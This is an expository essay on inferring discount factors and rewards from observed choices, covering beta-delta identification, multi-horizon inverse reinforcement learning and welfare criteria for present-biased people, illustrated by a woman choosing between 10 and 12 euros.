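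Both theorems prove that a misleading set of rewards exists, but that set may be implausible. Few people would accept that going home from a gym is as bad as the benefits of exercise are good. Economists usually exclude such possibilities by fixing the reward of one action in every state, often at zero. If going home is always worth 0, only the rewards in the first column are possible. Kang shows that this assumption, together with a known discount factor, determines every other reward. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the researcher fixed the reward of buying a new engine, whose cost he could look up.

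Kang calls the assumption a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call it substantive, because it affects many predictions about new situations and the data cannot refute it. The gym example supports their view. If the woman feels wretched whenever she walks out, a model that sets that reward to zero would still reproduce her behaviour perfectly, but would lead to the wrong advice at a discount factor of 0.95. The assumption is safest where there is independent evidence for it, as with the price of an engine.

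### When the discount factors are unknown too

If observers do not know the discount factors either, a good fit is not evidence for any particular values of them. Abbring and colleagues prove this for sophisticated beta-delta discounters. Once the reward of one action is fixed in every state, each possible pair of β and δ has exactly one set of rewards that reproduces the choice probabilities. The proof starts with the last period, where choices involve no future and so reveal that period's rewards directly. These rewards and the assumed β and δ determine what the future is worth in the period before, and any part of the choices that this future value does not explain must be due to that period's rewards. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

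If a one-factor model reproduces someone's behaviour, that does not support the assumption that they have only one discount factor. When rewards are free to vary, a model with β = 0.5 would reproduce the same behaviour equally well, and assuming a single factor hides this ambiguity without reducing it.

Additional assumptions about the rewards can make it possible to infer how much people care about the future. In earlier work, Abbring and Daljord formalised one such assumption, which economists call an exclusion restriction. It assumes that some circumstance changes the value of the future without changing the reward an action brings now. If people respond to that circumstance, they must care about the future, and the size of their response shows how much.

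Suppose an action gives the same immediate reward in two situations and leads to a final period in both. In that period, people choose the zero-reward option half the time in the first situation and a tenth of the time in the second. In this model, the value of reaching a final state is minus the logarithm of the zero-reward option's share of choices, so it is 0.69 in the first situation and 2.30 in the second. If the log-odds of taking the action are 0.64 higher in the second situation, people count the difference of 1.61 at about 0.40 of its full value. In a beta-delta model, this fraction is β times δ, the weight on the next period.

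Separating β from δ requires at least three periods. Someone in the first period discounts rewards in the second by βδ and rewards in the third by βδ², and foresees that she will weigh the third period differently once she reaches the second. Two exclusion restrictions then usually narrow the possible pairs of β and δ to a finite number, and in the simplest case to one.

This result assumes unlimited data. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people over three periods, with β at 0.80 and δ at 0.50. When they used the true choice probabilities, they recovered both values exactly. When they instead used 100 simulated data sets with ordinary sampling error, the estimates of the product βδ stayed comparatively close to 0.40, but the separate estimates spread out along a curve, with higher values of β paired with lower values of δ. A model with a single exponential discount factor, fitted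 to data from the same simulated people, estimated that factor at 0.40.

People with the same product can differ enormously in how they value the more distant future:

| β | δ | Weight after 1 period | After 3 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.0001 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.0008 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.256 | 0.054 |
| 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.361 | 0.252 |

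All four would give up 1 unit of satisfaction now for 3 in the next period, but only the last would give it up for 5 in ten periods' time. Such data best measure the proportion of value kept over the first step, which is also the number in Theorem 9. Observers can use it to predict how someone trades the present against the near future, but advising her as if she were far-sighted requires information that the data barely contain.

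Abbring and colleagues also studied households buying margarine. A rival brand's price should not affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today, but it helps predict future prices. Future prices matter because buying a brand can make a household loyal to it. A purchase is therefore informative only if it changes which brand the household is loyal to. The data contained 3,400 usable comparisons, far more than the two the theory requires, yet they report the same difficulty in estimating β and δ separately. They withhold the estimates because they can no longer access the processed data, which had not been cleared for publication.

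In an earlier analysis of these purchases, Daljord, Dubé and Kong assumed a single discount factor and estimated it at 0.41 per week. Taken literally, this means households give a saving four weeks away less than 3% of the weight of an immediate one. If the estimate mainly reflects the product of β and δ, as it did in the simulation, it could equally come from a β of 0.42 and a δ of 0.98, which would give the same saving a weight of 39%.

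Economists have fitted present-biased models to decisions about mammograms, welfare benefits and insecticide-treated bed nets, but the proofs behind such estimates need care. Abbring and Daljord showed that Hanming Fang and Yang Wang's argument that their mammography model is identifiable was incorrect and incomplete, although Abbring and colleagues think the model may still be identifiable. Their own results apply only to sophisticated people, who foresee their own changes of mind. The results do not readily extend to naive people, for whom observers must also estimate how wrong their expectations are.

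A beta-delta discounter is the simplest mixture, with one of its two factors set to zero. A mixture of two ordinary factors has three unknowns, the factors and the weight between them, so observers would need at least three exclusion restrictions, and their estimates would probably be even less precise. Daljord, Nekipelov and Park showed that in a special kind of problem, where a particular action ends the process, observers can recover an entire discount function without assuming its form. Even then, the estimated curve would not reveal a person's mixture, because very different mixtures can produce almost the same curve.

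### Several experts with one goal

Values seem easier to infer if observers can watch several people who want the same thing but look different distances ahead. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of intensive care doctors, who all want patients to recover but differ in how quickly they take them off a ventilator. A doctor who does this sooner may be giving more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition. In their model, all the experts share a reward function, and each has one exponential discount factor, which the observer doesn't know.

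Earlier researchers had shown that two such experts can be enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if the observer knows both discount factors. Yao and colleagues found that if the observer has the factors wrong, either no rewards can explain all the experts' behaviour, which at least reveals the mistake, or a unique set of rewards explains it perfectly but may be false.

Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated worlds, using exact knowledge of how each expert behaved. In one world, the experts had to weigh the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. With two experts in this world, some set of rewards fitted their behaviour perfectly for every combination of discount factors tested. About 40% of these sets generalised badly, with errors above 0.5 on new tasks. With three experts, in all three worlds, the true combination was the only one on a grid of factors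 spaced 0.01 apart for which any set of rewards fitted.

The third expert helps because all the experts have the same rewards. Each new expert adds one equation for every action in every state, but only one unknown for every state, which is that expert's value for the state. With more experts, the equations increasingly outnumber the unknowns, until wrong discount factors lead to contradictions.

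Real data would rule out fewer combinations of discount factors and rewards because, as Yao and colleagues point out, their algorithm for noisy experts only has to match behaviour to within some tolerance. Their other algorithm, for experts who never make mistakes, found the right order of the three discount factors but not their values. The rewards it learned still worked well on new tasks, with average errors below 0.04 in all three worlds. Observers might therefore learn a shared goal quite accurately without knowing exactly how far ahead each expert looks. But the experts were simulations that fitted the method's assumptions. Doctors may differ in their goals as well as their horizons, and Yao and colleagues leave that case to future work.

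These results do not show that observers could recover several horizons within one person. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, each expert acts separately, and the observer knows which actions belong to which expert. The woman who gives equal weight to daily factors of 0.5 and 0.95 has only one pattern of behaviour, which always reflects both factors, so each additional factor in a model of her adds unknowns without adding equations.

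The method might suit a person with a variable discount factor better. If she is impatient when tired and patient when rested, and observers know which state she is in, they could treat the two states as two experts. They would have to assume that tiredness changes only her horizon, not what she enjoys. With just two states, they could also find, as Yao and colleagues did with two experts, that any pair of discount factors fits her behaviour.

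### Observations that narrow the possibilities

Observers who can make offers to a person, not just watch her, can measure her discount function without knowing her other rewards. Suppose they add a small treat to one of two options. The log-odds of her choosing that option rise by u, the treat's value to her, if she receives it at once, and by D(t)·u if she receives it after a delay t. Dividing the second increase by the first gives D(t), whatever else she likes or dislikes about the options. This works if the choice leaves no later decisions to make and she consumes the treat when it arrives. The second condition is a reason to avoid money, which she could spend later.

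Distinguishing between similar weights on a delayed reward takes many choices. Suppose that adding an immediate treat to an option would raise the share of choices for it from 50% to 88%. If the treat were delayed, it would raise the share to 62% with a weight of 0.25, and to 60% with a weight of 0.20. Even if the observers already knew the effect of the immediate treat, they would need more than 3,000 choices with the delayed treat and as many without it for the difference between these two weights to reach twice its standard error. Few people would answer so many questions, and pooling answers from different people can make each person appear to have several horizons.

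Observing choices at different delays also helps to determine the rewards. Suppose the woman who discounts by 1/(1 + t) can join a second gym, where members wait an extra day before their first session, and the wait itself carries no penalty. If she is naive, she would join 76% of the time under the first set of rewards in the table and over 99% of the time under the second. The two sets were indistinguishable at the first gym because the reward for buying a membership offset the change at a delay of one day, but no single reward for buying can offset it at both one day and two.

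Preference reversals are the most direct evidence against a single discount factor. Abbring and colleagues recommend basing the inference on them, because their own exclusion restrictions detect reversals only indirectly. A reversal counts as such evidence only if the rewards stay the same. Someone who plans to work on Friday and then takes the day off may have discovered that the weather is good, and observers who assume her rewards are constant would mistake this for present bias. If observers choose the dates and repeat the comparison on many ordinary days, such coincidences are less likely to explain the results.

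Commitment provides different information, because someone who restricts her future choices gives up options and receives nothing at the time. Someone who simply enjoys immediate money has no reason to do this. In the experiment on tedious work by Augenblick and colleagues, the people who had shown present bias tended to accept a free commitment, which counts against the idea that they simply enjoyed immediate rewards. A refusal is harder to interpret, since naive planners see no need for commitment and even sophisticated ones may value flexibility more. Abbring and colleagues knew of no formal method that used demand for commitment to identify discount factors in models of this kind.

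Whether to allow for several horizons depends on how observers will use the result. One discount factor and a flexible set of rewards may be enough to predict what someone will do in familiar circumstances, and a second factor would only make the estimates less stable. To predict her response to a new kind of offer, or to advise her, observers should keep every combination of rewards and discount factors that fits her behaviour reasonably well and check whether the combinations agree. The four beta-delta discounters with a product of 0.40 agree about a sacrifice that pays off threefold in the next period, so observers can predict that choice without knowing which of the four describes her. They disagree about the sacrifice that pays off after ten periods, so asking her about an offer with a similar delay would be more useful than asking her to make any number of further choices about tomorrow.

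## Which horizon counts as the person's values

Suppose observers know exactly how one woman discounts, despite the limits on what behaviour reveals. She is again a sophisticated beta-delta discounter with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99 per day, so a fifth of her weight is on the present day alone and the rest is on a horizon of a hundred days. She can have 10 euros on day ten or 12 euros on day eleven. She will spend the money the day it arrives, so the amounts measure her enjoyment.

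Today she prefers the 12 euros. She foresees that she will want the 10 euros on day ten, so she pays a friend 1 euro to hold the money until day eleven. On day ten she asks for the 10 euros and offers the friend 40 cents to hand them over.

| | 10 euros on day ten | 12 euros on day eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Her valuation today | 7.24 | 8.60 |
| Her valuation on day ten | 10 | 9.50 |
| Short horizon alone, on day ten | 10 | 0 |
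| Long horizon alone, on day ten | 10 | 11.88 |

The same discount function explains why she paid for the arrangement and why she now wants to escape it, but it does not determine whether the friend should give her the money.

### The view from a distance

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin argue for the long-run criterion. They judge a person's behaviour from an imagined period before any decision, when she has nothing to gain immediately. In the beta-delta model, this means setting β to 1. The 12 euros are then worth 11.88 on day ten, so the friend should refuse.

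The premise is that the extra weight on the present is a mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite George Akerlof, who described procrastination as a kind of illusion that makes today's costs seem larger than they are in the person's true preferences. They also criticize the main alternative, the Pareto criterion, which ranks one outcome above another only if none of the person's successive selves objects. The woman prefers the 12 euros on every day from day zero to day nine, yet her objection on day ten would block the ranking.

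Some of the harm from present bias is clear under either criterion. Suppose that a naive person with a β of 0.9 has a chore that takes 10 units of effort on day zero, and that the effort grows by 5% with each day of delay. Doing it the next day seems to take only 0.9 · 10.5 = 9.45 units, so she postpones it, and she reasons the same way every day. If a deadline forces her to do it on day thirty, it takes 43 units. On day zero she would have preferred doing it at once to doing it on day thirty, and all her later selves would have been glad to find it done.

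The woman with the 12 euros is a harder case, because on day ten she really does prefer the 10. Calling that preference an error requires a reason to trust her earlier judgement more. Judging in advance may protect her from temptation, but it may also make her underrate a pleasure she can appreciate properly only when it is at hand.

The criterion also ignores how much weight she gives to each horizon. Even with a β of 0.1, which would put nine tenths of her weight on the present day, the friend would have to judge her by the factor of 0.99. If she has many horizons, the answer depends on how far ahead of the rewards the friend makes the judgement. Under a hyperbola with k = 0.25 per day, waiting an extra day reduces a reward's value by 7% when the reward is ten days away, but by only 0.3% when it is a year away. As the delay grows, the most patient component dominates, as the most patient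 economists did in Weitzman's average.

This choice of standpoint affects policy. Rasmusen (2012) describes Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi's model of smoking, in which cigarette taxes can raise welfare, defined as the utility of the smoker's earliest self.

In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a welfare criterion, though they expect long-run utility to prevail. They advise checking whether a conclusion holds under other assumptions. They also warn that people commit themselves for reasons unrelated to present bias, such as the pleasure of looking forward to something. If the woman paid her euro partly to enjoy ten days of anticipation, she has already received some of what she paid for.

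### Counting only uncontradicted choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the timing or presentation of the choice. This standard doesn't require deciding which self is mistaken. But the woman chooses the 12 euros on day zero and the 10 on day ten, so neither is unambiguously better, and the standard gives the friend no guidance.

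For beta-delta discounters, Bernheim and Rangel work out exactly when one plan improves on another. If plan A gives satisfaction a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and plan B gives b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, A is unambiguously better only if

a₀ + βδa₁ + (βδ)²a₂ + … > b₀ + βδb₁ + βδ²b₂ + …

The right-hand side is the ordinary beta-delta value of B. On the left, β reduces the value of A again with every day of delay, because the definition covers every sequence of decisions that could lead her to an outcome, including sequences in which she faces the temptation again each day.

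The test can therefore be extremely demanding. A payment on day eleven is unambiguously better for her than 10 euros on day ten only if it exceeds 94 euros, and unambiguously worse only if it is below 1.36 euros. When the choice is between 10 euros today and a payment tomorrow, however, the test has a single threshold of 12.63 euros and ranks any amount above or below it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with short periods and a noticeable present bias, their criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

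By paying for the arrangement, the woman chose which of her choices should count. That does not settle the matter, because she made this choice on day zero too. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice made in advance cannot show whether choices made in advance are the better guide to a person's values.

They consider making the criterion more precise by excluding some choices. One way is to count only decisions that fix a whole plan at a single moment, and ignore those made in stages. For someone dividing her wealth over a lifetime, the best plan is then the one she prefers at the start, because only then can she choose among complete plans. This comes close to the long-run criterion, but it does not resolve the friend's case. The conflict remains there because the two payments differ only on days ten and eleven, so a single decision on day ten can also fix the whole plan.

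One could also follow the preference she has more often. Counting days favours the 12 euros by ten to one. But people may face choices about immediate pleasures more often than about distant ones, so counting choices could favour the 10 euros.

Bernheim and Rangel are more confident about excluding choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options, such as when American visitors to Britain look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. A bystander can pull them back without a theory of their true preferences. If the woman had misread the date of the larger payment when she asked for the 10 euros, the friend could refuse on similar grounds. If she had not known on day zero that she would miss lunch on day ten, the original arrangement would be the mistaken choice.

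### A planner and a series of doers

In Thaler and Shefrin's planner-doer model, the planner cares about lifetime satisfaction and tries to restrain the short-sighted doer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes the model in its account of Thaler's work on self-control problems, which prevent people from carrying out their best plans even when they can work out what those plans are. In *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine model a similar conflict as a game between a patient long-run self and a series of impulsive short-run selves. Restraining the short-run selves reduces the long-run self's utility, and mental strain makes temptation harder to resist.

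In these models, welfare includes the short-run selves' enjoyment but not their impatience. The planner values the 10 euros on day ten at 10 and the 12 euros at 11.88, a difference of 1.88. But the effort of self-control can change which choice is better. If resisting temptation is as bad as losing 3 euros, she should give in when nothing else restrains her. A lock that nobody can open would remove the temptation and let her gain the 1.88 without a struggle. But if the friend might relent, and she spends day ten struggling with the urge to plead, waiting is worth only 8.88, and even the planner would do better if the friend handed over the 10 euros.

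The main problem is that the model's conclusion in favor of the planner's goals is built in, because its designer chose the planner's utility as the measure of welfare. One could instead treat the two parts of the person as members of a household, each with a claim, but would then need a rule for settling their disputes. Brain scans do not establish that there are two such agents, and even if they did, they would not show which one should decide.

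The boundary between the agents can also depend on how the modeller divides time. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) show in *Timing and Self‐Control* that if the short-run self cares only about the current period, the standard model is too sensitive to the timing of decisions, and even to extra periods in which nobody acts. If each day became two periods, the woman's self on the morning of day ten would care nothing about that evening. The problem disappears when the short-run self looks some way ahead, but then it has its own horizon, and the modeller can no longer dismiss it as caring nothing about the future.

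### Giving the short horizon its weight

Perhaps the woman's short horizon reflects something she cares about. LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* defends this view by comparing a person's future selves to other people. Someone with close friends has reason to favour them over strangers, and someone who feels closer to tomorrow's self than to next year's may have reason to favour tomorrow's. The argument does not require anyone to favour the near future, and a person without such bonds may remain neutral.

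On this view the woman's request on day ten deserves respect, because 10 is more than 9.50. But her payment on day zero also deserved respect. She made it when both dates were far away and she had no special attachment to day ten, and she made it because she expected the friend to refuse. If friends always gave in, a sophisticated person would never pay for their help, so respecting every present concern would prevent her from acting on the concerns she has in advance.

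The classic objection is that the woman who waits is compensated, because she receives the 12 euros herself, while someone who gives up a pleasure so that a stranger can have a larger one gets nothing back. A defender can answer that this assumes the unity between her selves that the comparison with friends calls into question.

In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) uses the term "bias towards the near" for caring less about the more distant future for reasons other than doubt that it will arrive. Hume, whom Parfit quotes, said that he always resolved to prefer the greater good when he thought about an action a year away. Parfit also reports C. I. Lewis's view that this bias is too clearly irrational to be worth discussing.

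In Parfit's best-known example of time bias, a patient wakes unable to remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope it was the ten hours, because those would be over. If that preference is reasonable, the timing of a pain can matter in itself, and someone who condemns the bias towards the near needs a further argument. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, a chapter on Parfit's legacy, concludes that Henry Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong to think that most people accept equal concern for every part of their lives.

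A different defence of discounting rests on personal identity. As a person's memories fade and her aims change, less of her may survive, which could be a reason to care less about her distant future. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this the best justification of discounting but argues that its standard version supports only a form of discounting that others can exploit. That version gives weight both to direct psychological connections, which fade, and to continuity, the unbroken chain of such connections.

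Suppose half of a woman's concern for her future depends on continuity, which never weakens, and half on connections that halve every ten years. Her concern falls to 75% after ten years, 62.5% after twenty and 56% after thirty. This is a mixture of two exponential curves, one of them flat, and it leads to the same reversals as any other mixture.

### Whether reason requires a constant rate

Samuelson chose the exponential model for its simplicity. Callender (2023) explains in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* that after Strotz, the threat of exploitation gave the model normative force as a standard of rationality. If the friend gives in on day ten, the woman is an example of such exploitation. She has paid 1 euro to exchange the 10 for the 12 and 40 cents to exchange them back, and she ends up with the payment she could have had for nothing.

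Foresight does not always prevent such losses. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a sophisticated person with a β of 0.5 and no other discounting, who must do something once in the next three days. Doing it on day one costs 1 and brings no reward. Doing it on day two brings an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, and doing it on day three brings a reward of 1 at no cost. She knows she would act on day two, because acting would then be worth 5 - 0.5 · 8 = 1 to her and waiting only 0.5. From day one, acting on day two is worth 0.5 · (5 - 8) = -1.5, which is worse than the -1 from acting immediately. She therefore acts on day one and loses 1, although waiting until day three would have gained her 1.

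In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2018) constructs what he considers the best argument for the exponential standard. It combines a dominance argument, which rules out being left worse off in this way, with a requirement that time preferences not be arbitrary. On a natural reading, dominance supports time consistency and non-arbitrariness supports time invariance. By Halevy's result, these two properties together imply stationarity, and so exponential discounting.

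Callender rejects this argument. He holds that the ban on arbitrariness applies only to pure time preferences, which concern solely when something happens. Actual preferences also reflect circumstances that change with delay, such as the unknown hazard rates that can make hyperbolic discounting reasonable. He concludes that discounting at a non-constant rate is often rational.

Defenders of the standard can reply that someone who doubts a promise should put the doubt into her probabilities, and that the standard can then apply to whatever time preference is left. That preference may be hard to isolate in her choices, but a norm could still apply to it. *Pure and Impure Time Preferences* uses attitudes towards past events as evidence. It argues that if these attitudes are purer than attitudes towards the future, pure time preferences vary more between people than researchers had thought.

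In *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene accepts a conditional version of Callender's conclusion: if discounting for time is permissible at all, it need not be exponential. But Greene defends zero discounting as the norm, which would make both of the woman's horizons mistaken. By that norm, the friend should still hold on to the money, since 12 is more than 10. But the long horizon also discounts steeply. At a factor of 0.99 per day, a reward a year away keeps only 2.6% of its value, which O'Donoghue and Rabin themselves consider unrealistically impatient. Most people would have to give up much more than present bias to meet Greene's standard.

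Even if reason requires a constant discount factor, that requirement alone would not tell the friend what to do. A daily factor of 0.99 would remove the inconsistency by making the woman choose the 12 euros on both occasions, but a factor of 0.8 would also remove it, by making her choose the 10 on both.

The friend cannot infer the answer from the mixture either. If the short horizon should have weight w in judging her welfare and the long horizon 1 - w, the 12 euros are worth (1 - w) · 11.88 on day ten, so handing over the 10 is better if w is above about 0.16. Under the long-run criterion, w is zero, while someone who thinks the short horizon should keep the weight it has in her choices would set w to 0.2. Her choices would be the same whether she regarded the short horizon as a craving she would rather be without or as a reasonable fondness for enjoying today.
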